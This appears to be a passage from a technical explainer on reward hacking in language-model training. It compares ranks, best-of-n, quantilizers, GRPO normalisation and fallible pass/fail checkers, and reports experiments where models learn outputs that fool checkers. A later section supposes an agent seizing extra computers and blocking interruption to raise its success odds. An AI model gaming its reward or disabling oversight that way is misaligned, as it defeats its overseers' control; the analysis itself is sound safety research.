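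The policy maximises this ordinary return. DreamerV3 divides returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles when that spread exceeds 1, which rescales every return equally without capping any. An exploit that occurs in 1% of episodes barely changes those percentiles, so if it scores a million points, it still adds about 10,000 to the average return.

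## Ranks and group-relative scores

A logarithm shrinks large scores, but the result still depends on their size. A rank depends only on order, so an output that beats the same competitors gets the same rank whether it scores 100 or a million.

### The rank reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, reward an output by the share of the base policy's outputs for the same prompt that it beats, counting each tie as half a win:

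C(y) = P(U(z) < U(y)) + ½ × P(U(z) = U(y)), where z is a random output from the base policy.

C(y) is also the probability that y beats a base output when the one with the higher proxy reward wins. A policy's average rank is therefore its win rate against the base policy under U. In the three-output example, ordinary outputs have a rank of 0.45, good ones 0.9495 and exploits 0.9995. The exploit's lead over a good output shrinks from 98 points to 0.05 in rank, while the good output still leads an ordinary one by 0.50.

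If no two outputs have the same score, the ranks of base outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for any reward distribution, including normal and Pareto, because a tenth of the outputs are always in the bottom tenth. In the earlier Pareto example, the shift that raised the average reward by about 20 raises the average rank by only 0.0005, so at β = 1 the penalty is about twenty times the gain.

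Balashankar and colleagues prove that a strictly increasing transform of the scores leaves every rank unchanged. Ranks therefore do not depend on a reward model's arbitrary zero point, which caused problems for clips and logarithms, or on the 8th power that Zhang and colleagues used to give a reward model heavy tails.

Their training method, calibrate-and-transform, has three steps:

1. For each prompt, draw K outputs from the base policy and score them. A new output's estimated rank is the share of these K scores that it beats.
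2. Pass the rank through a function Φ.
3. Train with an ordinary KL penalty, using Φ(rank) as the reward.

They used K = 100, for which their error bound puts every estimated rank within 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability. The estimate can't distinguish between the very best outputs, because every output that beats the whole sample gets a rank of exactly 1.

The choice of Φ depends on how people will use the model. If it answers each prompt once, leaving the rank unchanged gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. If the developer will draw four answers and keep the best, Φ(u) = e^(10u) is nearly optimal because it gives more weight to differences near the top of the ranking. If the concern is an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst answer, Φ(u) = −e^(−10u) works well because it gives more weight to differences near the bottom.

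The choice of transform also affects how much an exploit gains. With plain ranks in the three-output example, the exploit's lead over a good output is 0.10 times the good output's lead over an ordinary one. This ratio rises to 0.65 with e^(10u) and falls to 0.003 with −e^(−10u). A transform that suits best-of-4 therefore removes much of the protection that ranking provided.

Balashankar and colleagues trained versions of PaLM 2 with PPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human choices about 77% of the time. At equal KL divergence, plain ranks gave higher win rates than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation. The exponential transforms improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation, and worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% on harmlessness.

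They also report that ranking reduces reward hacking. They added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, then tested the model on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. The calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. But an exact rank never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so ranking alone can't explain the improvement, which probably comes from ties or from how they trained the calibrated models.

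### What a high rank costs

Because the ranks of base outputs always have the same distribution, the cost of optimising them is the same for every reward model. Let λ = 1/β, and let s be the share of base outputs that beat a given output, so that its rank is 1 − s. Tilting multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to e^(−λs). Under the base policy s is uniform, so under the tilted policy its density is close to

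λe^(−λs),

provided λ is more than about 5. This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, so the average rank is 1 − 1/λ. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities grew:

KL ≈ average of ln(λe^(−λs)) = ln λ − λ × (1/λ) = ln λ − 1.

An average rank of 0.9 costs about 1.3 nats and one of 0.99 costs about 3.6. Each tenfold reduction in β adds 2.3 nats.

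The same density caps growth much more tightly than boundedness alone. Since λe^(−λs) is never more than λ, no output becomes more than about λ times as likely, whereas the general cap for a reward with a range of 1 is e^λ. In the earlier worst case, a one-in-a-million exploit took over the policy at β = 0.05. With a rank reward and no ties, it would make up only about 20 in a million outputs, because other outputs would always rank just below it.

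Best-of-n selection pays almost the same price. The best of n draws has an average rank of n/(n + 1), and the KL divergence from the base policy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the average rank is 0.94 and the KL divergence from the base policy is 1.84 nats. A tilted policy with λ = 17 reaches the same average rank with a divergence only 0.002 nats smaller. A third method draws outputs until one passes a fixed threshold. If a fraction w of base outputs pass, the average rank is 1 − w/2 and the divergence is ln(1/w).

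| Average rank | Tilted policy (nats) | Best-of-n (nats) | Threshold (nats) | Draws, best-of-n | Average draws, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.94 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.91 | 99 | 50 |

A threshold needs about half as many draws but moves further from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion when they compare the two methods in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

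Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula for the divergence of best-of-n, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for any n, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every output is rare. For example, if no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats. The formula overstates the divergence considerably for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps repeating the same few answers.

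### An exploit ranked first stays first

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so first applying a sigmoid, a logarithm or any other strictly increasing transform does not change which output it picks. Likewise, if an exploit has the highest score, converting scores to ranks removes its large margin but leaves it on top.

The table shows the three-output example under best-of-n and under the rank-tilted policy, with the same number used for n and λ.

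| n or λ | Exploits, best-of-n | Average V, best-of-n | Exploits, rank-tilted | Average V, rank-tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.28 | 1.5% | 1.85 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.60 | 2.2% | 1.95 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.81 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.74 | 100% | 0.00 |

The rank-tilted policy reaches a higher average V than any of the smooth transforms, which peaked at 1.89, but it then collapses as they do. The exploit scores 0.05 above a good output, which puts the crossover at β ≈ 0.011, or λ ≈ 92. Best-of-n holds up longer because an exploit can win only if it is among the n draws, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 draws.

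At λ = 100, exploits have become 600 times as likely, which exceeds the growth cap of λ. The cap assumes that no outputs tie, but here all good outputs have the same score, which helps the rare exploits take over. The good outputs share a rank of 0.9495, so none of them ranks close to the exploits. If each output had a slightly different score, the best good outputs would rank almost as high as the exploits, and at λ = 100 exploits would make up 9.5% of outputs, the same as under best-of-100.

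Ties between good outputs and exploits have the opposite effect. If we clip the scores at 2 before selecting and break ties at random, exploits stay at 1% of the selected outputs even at n = 1,000, and average V is 1.98. Clipping can change what best-of-n picks because it isn't strictly increasing.

Ranking also can't correct an order determined mostly by error, so under heavy-tailed error it fails at large λ, as threshold selection does.

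### How good best-of-n can be

Best-of-n is hard to beat if the scorer mostly gets the order right. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a scorer by its pairwise error, which is an average over pairs of outputs drawn from the base policy. A pair counts as 1 if U and V rank the two outputs in opposite orders, ½ if exactly one of U and V ties them, and 0 if U and V agree.

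In the three-output example, the pairwise error is 0.0011, because a comparison goes wrong only when it includes an exploit. The average squared error, a more common measure, is 10. If exploits scored a million instead of 100, the squared error would grow to a billion, but the pairwise error would stay at 0.0011. The pairwise error therefore suits a method that ignores the size of scores.

Sriraman and Block then compare best-of-n with any other policy by true win rate, which is how often an output beats a base output on V. Best-of-n falls short of the other policy by at most the sum of two terms, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The first is n times the pairwise error, which covers the damage from exploits. The second measures how much of the other policy's probability lies on outputs that it makes more than about n times as likely as the base policy does, which best-of-n can't imitate.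 Raising n increases the first term and shrinks the second, so the best n lies in between. In the example, average V peaks at 1.89 when n ≈ 45.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the base policy and scores the samples can beat the best balance of these two terms by more than a logarithmic factor. Tuned best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for win rate. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal, but they measured the scorer by squared error and success by average true reward, where a few extreme outputs can have a large effect.

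Under the theorem, best-of-n remains vulnerable at large n because the exploit term keeps growing. Sriraman and Block prevent extra draws from weakening the guarantee by drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the top 1/M, with M fixed in advance. This method is a quantilizer, and in the limit of many draws it makes no output more than M times as likely as before. Its shortfall is at most a term proportional to M times the pairwise error, plus the part it can't imitate, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N.

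In the example with M = 10, drawing 1,000 outputs and choosing from the top 100 returns an exploit about 1% of the time, and average V is about 1.90. Best-of-1,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time, and average V is 0.74. But the developer still has to choose M, and at M = 1,000, with many draws, only exploits remain in the top group. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the more common method where developers can tune n.

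Their guarantee covers how often an output wins, and they prove that a small pairwise error gives no similar guarantee for the average true value. Suppose a tenth of the base policy's outputs share the top score, and one in a hundred of these is worthless. A method that picks at random from the top-scoring outputs returns a worthless one 1% of the time. If the other top outputs are worth 1 each, the average loss is 0.01, and if they are worth a million each, it is 10,000. The pairwise error is about 0.001 in both cases. A high win rate is also weak evidence of safety when a few outputs could do great harm, because a disastrous answer counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse answer does.

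### Scores relative to a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares outputs with each other during training, so it needs no reference sample from the base policy. For each prompt, it draws a group of outputs from the current policy and gives each one an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the formula as

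A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation + a tiny constant),

where r is the output's reward. The constant prevents division by zero, and a group whose outputs all score the same produces no update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division puts prompts with different reward ranges on the same scale.

Suppose that in a group of eight, seven outputs have the same score and one is ahead by d. The mean is d/8 above the seven, so the leader is 7d/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is d√7/8. The leader's advantage is therefore

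(7d/8)/(d√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and each of the others gets −0.38. The lead d cancels, so the result is the same for a lead of 0.01, 1 or a million. (Some programs divide the squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the standard deviation, which gives 2.47.)

Normalising rewards within a group limits both extreme scores and extreme penalties without any clip. In a group of eight, no output's advantage can exceed about 2.47. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that however severely a developer punishes one output in a group of K, its advantage never falls below −(K − 1)/√K. In a group of 16 that limit is −3.75, and the other 15 outputs each get about +0.25, including any exploits that the developer didn't catch.

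*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The advantage then depends only on rank, so the output with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1. An output's average advantage is therefore its win rate against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

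In larger groups, an outlier affects every other output's advantage. The table shows a group from the three-output example with four ordinary outputs, three good ones and an exploit. For comparison, one column replaces the exploit with a fifth ordinary output, and another ranks the eight outputs before applying the formula.

| Output | Score | Advantage, no exploit in group | Advantage, with exploit | Advantage, ranked first |
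|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.77 | −0.40 | −0.96 |
| Good | 2 | 1.29 | −0.34 | 0.72 |
| Exploit | 100 | | 2.64 | 1.67 |

When a group contains one exploit, the good outputs' advantage turns negative, and the update pushes their probability down almost as strongly as that of ordinary outputs. This does little damage at the start of training, when fewer than 1% of groups contain an exploit. Ranking the scores before computing advantages prevents the sign change. With raw scores, an exploit's lead over a good output is 49 times the good output's lead over an ordinary one, averaged over the groups the base policy would produce. With ranks, it is 0.24 times.

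This protection fades as training succeeds, because outputs are compared with others from the current policy. Once nearly all outputs are good, a typical group with an exploit also contains seven good outputs. The exploit gets 2.65 and the good outputs get −0.38, a wider gap than the one between good and ordinary outputs at the start. With ranks against a fixed base sample, the exploit's lead would still be 0.05. The moving clip in Fu and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness.

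### Small differences become large ones

Dividing by the group's standard deviation caps a lead of a million, but it also enlarges a lead of 0.01. If all eight outputs in a group are equally good and one leads by 0.01 only because of noise in the reward model, the update is as strong as for a real improvement. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that with a reward model's noisy scores, removing the division improved both the quality and variety of the trained model's outputs. With sparse rewards and no noise, removing it made little difference.

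Dividing by the standard deviation has a related effect on pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of eight, it triples deviations from the mean if one output passes but only doubles them if four pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts. This bias is risky when the checker makes mistakes, because a false positive gets the largest possible advantage when every other output in its group fails. Li and colleagues make the same observation about programs that cheat their tests.

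*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a severe failure of this kind. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. The agents also earned a small bonus, with a coefficient of 0.1, for predicting their next observation. Wang designed the bonus to change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

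But the tasks were hard, so in many groups every attempt failed. Most of the reward differences within those groups then came from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus's coefficient. Agents learned to make their next observation perfectly predictable and stopped completing tasks. This happened with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the advantages were about equally large in all three. When Wang removed only the division, the agents performed as well as those trained without the bonus.

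Group size also mattered. The software pooled every step from the four attempts at a task, up to 200 steps, and calculated one mean and one standard deviation. A single advantage can reach at most 1.5 in a group of four but about 14 in a group of 200, and Wang measured values between 5 and 9. A larger group gives a better estimate of the average but lets a single outlier have more influence.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, uses the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the main difference between GRPO and its variants. Without the division, a response that scores 0.01 above the other seven in its group gets an advantage of about 0.009, so noise stays small. But the division also capped the advantage, and without it a lead of a million gives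 875,000. A developer who drops the division therefore needs to bound the scores themselves, for example with a clip, a centred sigmoid or a rank against the base policy.

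## Which outputs share the top score

A pass/fail checker already gives a bounded reward of 1 for every output it accepts and 0 for every output it rejects. All accepted outputs tie, so the result of strong optimisation depends on the top-score set, meaning all the outputs that receive the highest possible reward.

### Where strong optimisation ends

Let A be the probability that the checker accepts an output from the base policy. Before renormalising, tilting multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exp(1/β) and leaves the rejected ones alone, so

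pass rate = A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

As β shrinks, the pass rate goes to 1, but the mix of accepted outputs stays the same because their probabilities all grow by the same factor. If the base policy writes correct proofs nine times as often as false proofs that fool the checker, so does the tilted policy at every β. In the limit, the tilted policy is the base policy restricted to the top-score set. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy among policies that always pass. The divergence is ln(1/A), where A is the base policy's pass rate, or 2.3 nats if A is 10%.

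The β needed to get near the limit varies by prompt. Dymetman calculates that a 90% pass rate takes a β of about 0.45 if the base policy passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time. At a β of 0.23, a prompt with a base pass rate of 0.1% reaches only about 7%.

A hard clip behaves in the same way, because every score above the limit c becomes c. If all other outputs score at least g below c, the odds of the tilted policy producing one of them are at most

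((1 − A)/A) × e^(−g/β),

where A is now the base probability of scoring c or more. In the three-output example with a clip at 2, good outputs and exploits share the top score, so A is 0.1 and g is 2. Ordinary outputs make up 14% of the tilted policy's outputs at β = 0.5 and 0.3% at β = 0.25. The rest are always 99% good outputs and 1% exploits. With a clip at 5, only the exploits share the top score.

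Under a strictly increasing transform such as the sigmoid, only the outputs with the highest raw score share the top score. In practice, some ties still appear when ranks are estimated from a sample. With 100 base outputs, as in Balashankar and colleagues' method, about 1% of base outputs share the top rank.

### The share of accepted outputs that are good

Suppose every output is either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), and let p be the base success rate, the probability that the base policy's output is good. The checker accepts a fraction TPR of the good outputs (the true positive rate) and a fraction FPR of the bad ones (the false positive rate). The base policy then produces an accepted good output with probability p·TPR and an accepted bad one with probability (1 − p)·FPR, so

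share of accepted outputs that are good = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Tilting doesn't change this share, so the tilted policy's success rate approaches it as β shrinks. The table assumes that the checker accepts every good output.

| Base success rate | Limit with FPR = 1% | Limit with FPR = 0.1% | KL divergence at the limit, FPR = 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 2.2 |
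| 1% | 50% | 91% | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 4.6 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the checker classifies at least 99% of the base policy's outputs correctly in every row. But on the hardest tasks, 99% of the top-score set is worthless, because the base policy produces bad outputs that pass the checker far more often than it produces good ones. Good outputs and bad outputs that pass are equally common when the false positive rate is about equal to the base success rate.

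Strong optimisation multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by TPR/FPR. In the column for a 1% false positive rate, that factor is 100, and further optimisation cannot increase it. A stricter checker can therefore be worth having even if it rejects many good answers. If it accepted only half of the good outputs but a tenth as many bad ones, the factor would be 500, and the limit on the success rate, from a base rate of 1%, would rise from 50% to 83%. But the base pass rate would fall from 2% to 0.6%, so training would take longer to produce any rewarded outputs.

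A pass-or-fail reward also can't make true value rise and then collapse, as it does in the confident nonsense example. The tilted policy is a mixture of the accepted outputs and the rejected ones, each with a fixed average true value. As β shrinks, the weight moves steadily towards the accepted outputs, so true value steadily rises if TPR is greater than FPR and falls if TPR is less than FPR.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, which makes a checker's errors easy to underestimate. Suppose half the prompts have a base success rate of 50% and half have 0.01%, and the false positive rate is 1% on both. A developer who inspects accepted outputs from the base policy will find that only 3% are bad, because nearly all accepted outputs come from the easy prompts. After strong optimisation, both halves pass almost every time, and 50% of accepted outputs are bad. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li,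 Pandey and Chen, 2026) measures the same effect in a small experiment, where the bad share of all accepted outputs would rise by 0.057 even though the mix on each prompt stayed the same.

### Comparison with heavy-tailed error

When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, selecting outputs above an ever higher threshold eventually brings their average true value back to the base policy's level. Clipping the reward at c keeps the threshold from rising past c.

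For example, suppose 10% of base outputs are good, with V = 2, and the rest are bad, with V = 0. The error X is independent of V and follows the Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. A clip at c works like a checker that accepts a good output with probability P(X > c − 2) and a bad one with probability P(X > c).

| Clip limit | TPR/FPR | Good outputs in the top-score set |
|---|---|---|
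| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 3 | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.04 | 10.4% |

As the limit c rises, TPR/FPR approaches 1, so a very high score becomes almost no evidence of quality. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, the ratio would instead grow without bound, reaching about 4,700 at c = 5.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio stays fixed however strong the optimisation is, so the gain in true value can't disappear, but it may be tiny. On the hardest tasks in the earlier table, the success rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, which still leaves 99% of outputs worthless.

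### Quantilizers

The limiting policy has the same form as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected score. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

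*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses q for the size of the top fraction. If the top-score set has base probability A, the limiting policy is a quantilizer with q = A. Here, though, the developer doesn't choose q directly, because it depends on the checker and the base policy.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the quantilizer's growth cap of 1/q becomes 1/A. This cap holds at every β, whereas the general cap of exp(R/β) grows without limit as β shrinks. Taylor's main guarantee follows from the 1/q cap. If every action has an unknown cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution includes a disaster with a cost of a million and a probability of one in a million. The disaster adds 1 to the base distribution's average cost, and at most 100 to that of a quantilizer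 that draws from the top 1%. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost.

Carey's version of the theorem can be restated in terms of the reward error X = U − V. If the proxy reward never underestimates true value and the average error under the base distribution is at most k, then

average of V ≥ average of U − k/q.

For a checker that accepts every good output, the average error is (1 − p)·FPR, q is the base pass rate A, and the average reward in the limit is 1. The guarantee's right-hand side is then 1 − (1 − p)·FPR/A, which equals p/A, the share of accepted outputs that are good. The limiting policy achieves exactly this value, which is only 1% on the hardest tasks.

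The guarantee fails if the proxy can underestimate true value by any amount. Much of the base distribution's value may come from actions that score poorly, and a quantilizer discards those. Carey proves that only copying the base distribution then has any guarantee. If the proxy can greatly underestimate true value but never overestimates it by more than c, the best guarantee comes from either copying or full optimisation. The guarantee for full optimisation is the highest possible reward minus c, which is uninformative when U and V both lie between 0 and 1, since c is then 1.

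MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the cap on how much they can raise an action's probability compounds over steps. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a whole plan up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of complete plans would keep the cap at 10.

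Carey tested quantilizers by training agents to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games, each with a flawed proxy reward. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it every time. In one game, where the proxy was how far the agent leaned forward, the agent fell over instead of walking. The quantilizers achieved more true reward than these agents in all three games. Compared with agents that copied all the demonstrations, a quantilizer did substantially better only in the walking game, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only case where the theoretical guarantee applied.

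### An agent that maximises its chance of the top score

Tilted policies and quantilizers both have a base policy that limits how far they can move. Without one, bounding the reward gives much weaker protection. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and always chooses the plan most likely to succeed. An ordinary plan succeeds 99% of the time. Another succeeds 99.99% of the time because the agent also takes over extra computers and prevents anyone from interrupting it. The agent chooses the second plan because its expected reward is 0.0099 higher and nothing else counts in the reward. As long as success is uncertain, the agent can increase its expected reward by making success more likely, even though the reward is bounded.

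One response is to use a satisficing agent, which accepts any action that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that their threshold model of optimisation could describe an agent that picks randomly among acceptable actions. MIRI objects that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to meet the threshold. It replies that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. If the base probability of doing so is one in a million, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% does it at most once in 10,000 times. This reply is weaker for an agent whose base policy routinely writes and launches other software agents.

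A KL penalty provides similar protection only if it is large enough. Suppose the extreme plan has a base probability of one in a million and the ordinary plan is the only alternative. Tilting multiplies the odds of the extreme plan by exp(0.0099/β). At β = 0.01 the factor is only 2.7, so the extreme plan remains very rare. At β = 0.001 it is chosen 2% of the time, and below about β = 0.0007 it becomes the more likely choice. A pass-or-fail reward with a very small penalty therefore has much the same problem as one with no penalty.

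Bounding the reward makes a separate penalty for side effects easier to set. If the reward can't exceed 1, a penalty greater than 1 for disabling oversight outweighs any gain from doing so, provided the penalty is certain to apply. No fixed penalty can do this with an unbounded reward. But developers still have to anticipate the harmful action and detect it reliably.

Another reply is that training on a pass-or-fail reward may not produce an agent that deliberately maximises its probability of success. With a pass rate of 99.9% and GRPO groups of eight, every output passes in 99.2% of groups. Those groups produce no update, so there is little pressure to remove the last few failures. This makes extreme plans less likely to emerge from training, but doesn't help if the agent already plans this way.

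### Why real training can change the mix

The mix of accepted outputs never changes under the tilted policy, but real training may not reach that policy. Without a KL penalty, there is no unique optimum. Dymetman points out that a model that always gives the same accepted answer gets the same average reward as one that preserves all the variety of the base policy's accepted answers. The reward is perfect even if the repeated answer is a false positive.

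Even with a KL penalty, a model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, which 35% of the base policy's outputs do. The trained model chooses its last token from the middle one alone, so it can't generally match the last token to the first, but it can always pass by repeating one token.

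At β = 0.5, the most common sequence, 0-0-0, made up 37% of the trained model's outputs. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single token made up 97%, and at β = 0.1, 0-0-0 alone made up 97%. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six accepted sequences that had almost disappeared from the trained model's outputs. The same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only by passing the filter less often. Dymetman's argument implies that when a model can't reproduce the full mix of accepted outputs, small values of β favour those that are easy to produce reliably, which would include an exploit that works on every prompt.

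Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train directly towards the filtered model in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They use a family of divergences that lets them choose between concentrating on a few correct answers and covering all of them. On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, their method covered more of the problems than any earlier method. Preserving the mix works well with a checker as reliable as Lean, but with a weaker checker it would also preserve the base policy's false positives.

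### An experiment with exact probabilities

Li, Pandey and Chen tested how far training departs from the filtered model in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They gave a transformer with about 100,000 parameters the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and it answered each with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

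The experiment varied how many of the 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. At one extreme, the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem. At the other, it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64. The false positive rate was the same in both cases, because the checker always accepted one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem.

The base model gave the correct answer 44% of the time. Li and colleagues measured its hack share, the average probability across problems that an accepted answer was wrong, as 0.128. According to the theory, the tilted policy keeps this share at every β, and they confirmed this numerically. Strong optimisation should therefore give an accuracy of about 87%.

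They then trained without a KL penalty, using exact averages instead of samples, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. To imitate a developer who can't see true accuracy, they chose the smallest learning rate (the size of each training step) that brought the checker's pass rate to within 0.001 of the best. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the hack share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all problems had the same one, the hack share ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%.

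Of the two results, only the first clearly differs from the filtered model. The ten seeds ended with hack shares from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median of 0.11 was below the starting value. The average rose mostly because one seed collapsed.

The learning rate had a large effect, as the changes in hack share from the base model show.

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
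|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 (selected) | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| 0.03 | +0.33 | +0.65 (training diverged) |

Training with a shared wrong answer always ended with more hacking than training with separate ones, but whether hacking rose or fell relative to the base model depended on the learning rate. At 0.003 the checker's pass rate was also nearly perfect with a shared wrong answer, so the reward would have given a developer no reason to prefer the safer rate. The pattern also appeared under GRPO with groups of eight, where the change in hacking ranged from −0.10 with separate wrong answers to +0.66 with a shared one.

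### How shared parameters create the difference

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's use of the same parameters for every problem. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems too, but a rejection on another problem makes the answer less likely everywhere.

In the simplest case, an accepted answer receives an upward push proportional to 1 minus the current pass rate, and a rejected one receives a downward push proportional to the pass rate. If m of N problems accept the wrong answer and all problems affect each other equally, the net push is proportional to

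m × (1 − pass rate) − (N − m) × pass rate = m − N × pass rate.

The experiment began with a pass rate of about 47.5%. At that rate, the net push is 1 − 30.4 = −29.4 for a wrong answer that only one of the 64 problems accepts, and 64 − 30.4 = +33.6 for one that all of them accept. The push falls as the pass rate rises. An answer that 60 problems accept gets a push of +28 at a pass rate of 50% but −0.8 at 95%, so its probability can rise early in training and fall later.

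In a real model, problems don't contribute equally. Rejecting a wrong answer on a problem has little effect if the model rarely gives it there, because there is little probability to reduce. The base model had learned to give each separate wrong answer about six times as often on the problem where it was accepted as on the others. Li and colleagues therefore weight each problem by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly the problem affects the others.

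This weighted version correctly predicted the direction of the effect of other problems in 93% of cases when averaged over problems, and in 70% of cases for individual problems. The simple version was correct in 71% and 53% of cases, so for individual problems it was hardly better than guessing. Li and colleagues also found that influences their formula omits were about as large as the one it describes.

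Stronger evidence comes from training a separate copy of the base model on each problem, which almost eliminated the effect of sharing a wrong answer. Even when every problem had the same accepted wrong answer, the copies' hack share fell by 0.09 and their accuracy reached 95.9%. The copies still differed from the filtered model because ordinary training raises an accepted answer's probability faster when that answer is already more likely, and the correct answer was usually more likely.

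A KL penalty brought training back towards the filtered model, but this could do harm. With separate wrong answers, a β of 0.3 restored the original hack share and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty preserved mistakes that training would otherwise have removed.

### Two fixes that remove equally many errors

The same mechanism affects which of a checker's errors developers should fix first. Li and colleagues started from a base model that sometimes gave two kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepted. One was the same for all 64 problems, and the other was different for each. They compared making the checker reject the shared answer with making it reject all the separate answers. Each fix removed 64 accepted errors, one per problem, so the two would look equal in an audit that counted errors.

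At the selected learning rate, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the separate ones, a gap of about 8 points. At the next higher rate, where training strongly amplified the shared answer, the gap was 38 points. The checker's average reward stayed above 0.97 in every case, so it did not reflect these gaps in accuracy.

The larger gap depends on the learning rate, and shared parameters explain only part of it. In a version of the policy with separate parameters for each problem, the gap was still 6 points, because the base model gave the two kinds of wrong answer with different probabilities. If these effects add up, shared parameters account for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher rate, but only about 2 of the 8 at the selected rate, and that 2-point contribution is too small to distinguish from zero.

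The experiment is also much simpler than training a large language model. The answers were two digits long, and Li and colleagues planted the exploits instead of letting the model discover them. A language model might use the same general method to fool a checker across prompts without repeating any exact text, and they haven't measured whether their account holds in that case. But in this experiment, the false positive rate and base success rate were not enough to predict how many accepted answers would be good after training.

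## Training on bounded rewards that can be fooled

In the multiplication experiment, the researchers chose which wrong answers the checker would accept. Other groups have trained full-sized language models on pass-or-fail or 0-to-1 rewards. Some planted flaws in the checker, and others used flaws that an ordinary checker or judge already has. No output could score above 1 in any of these studies, so none of the rewards had a heavy tail, yet some runs still ended with a useless model.

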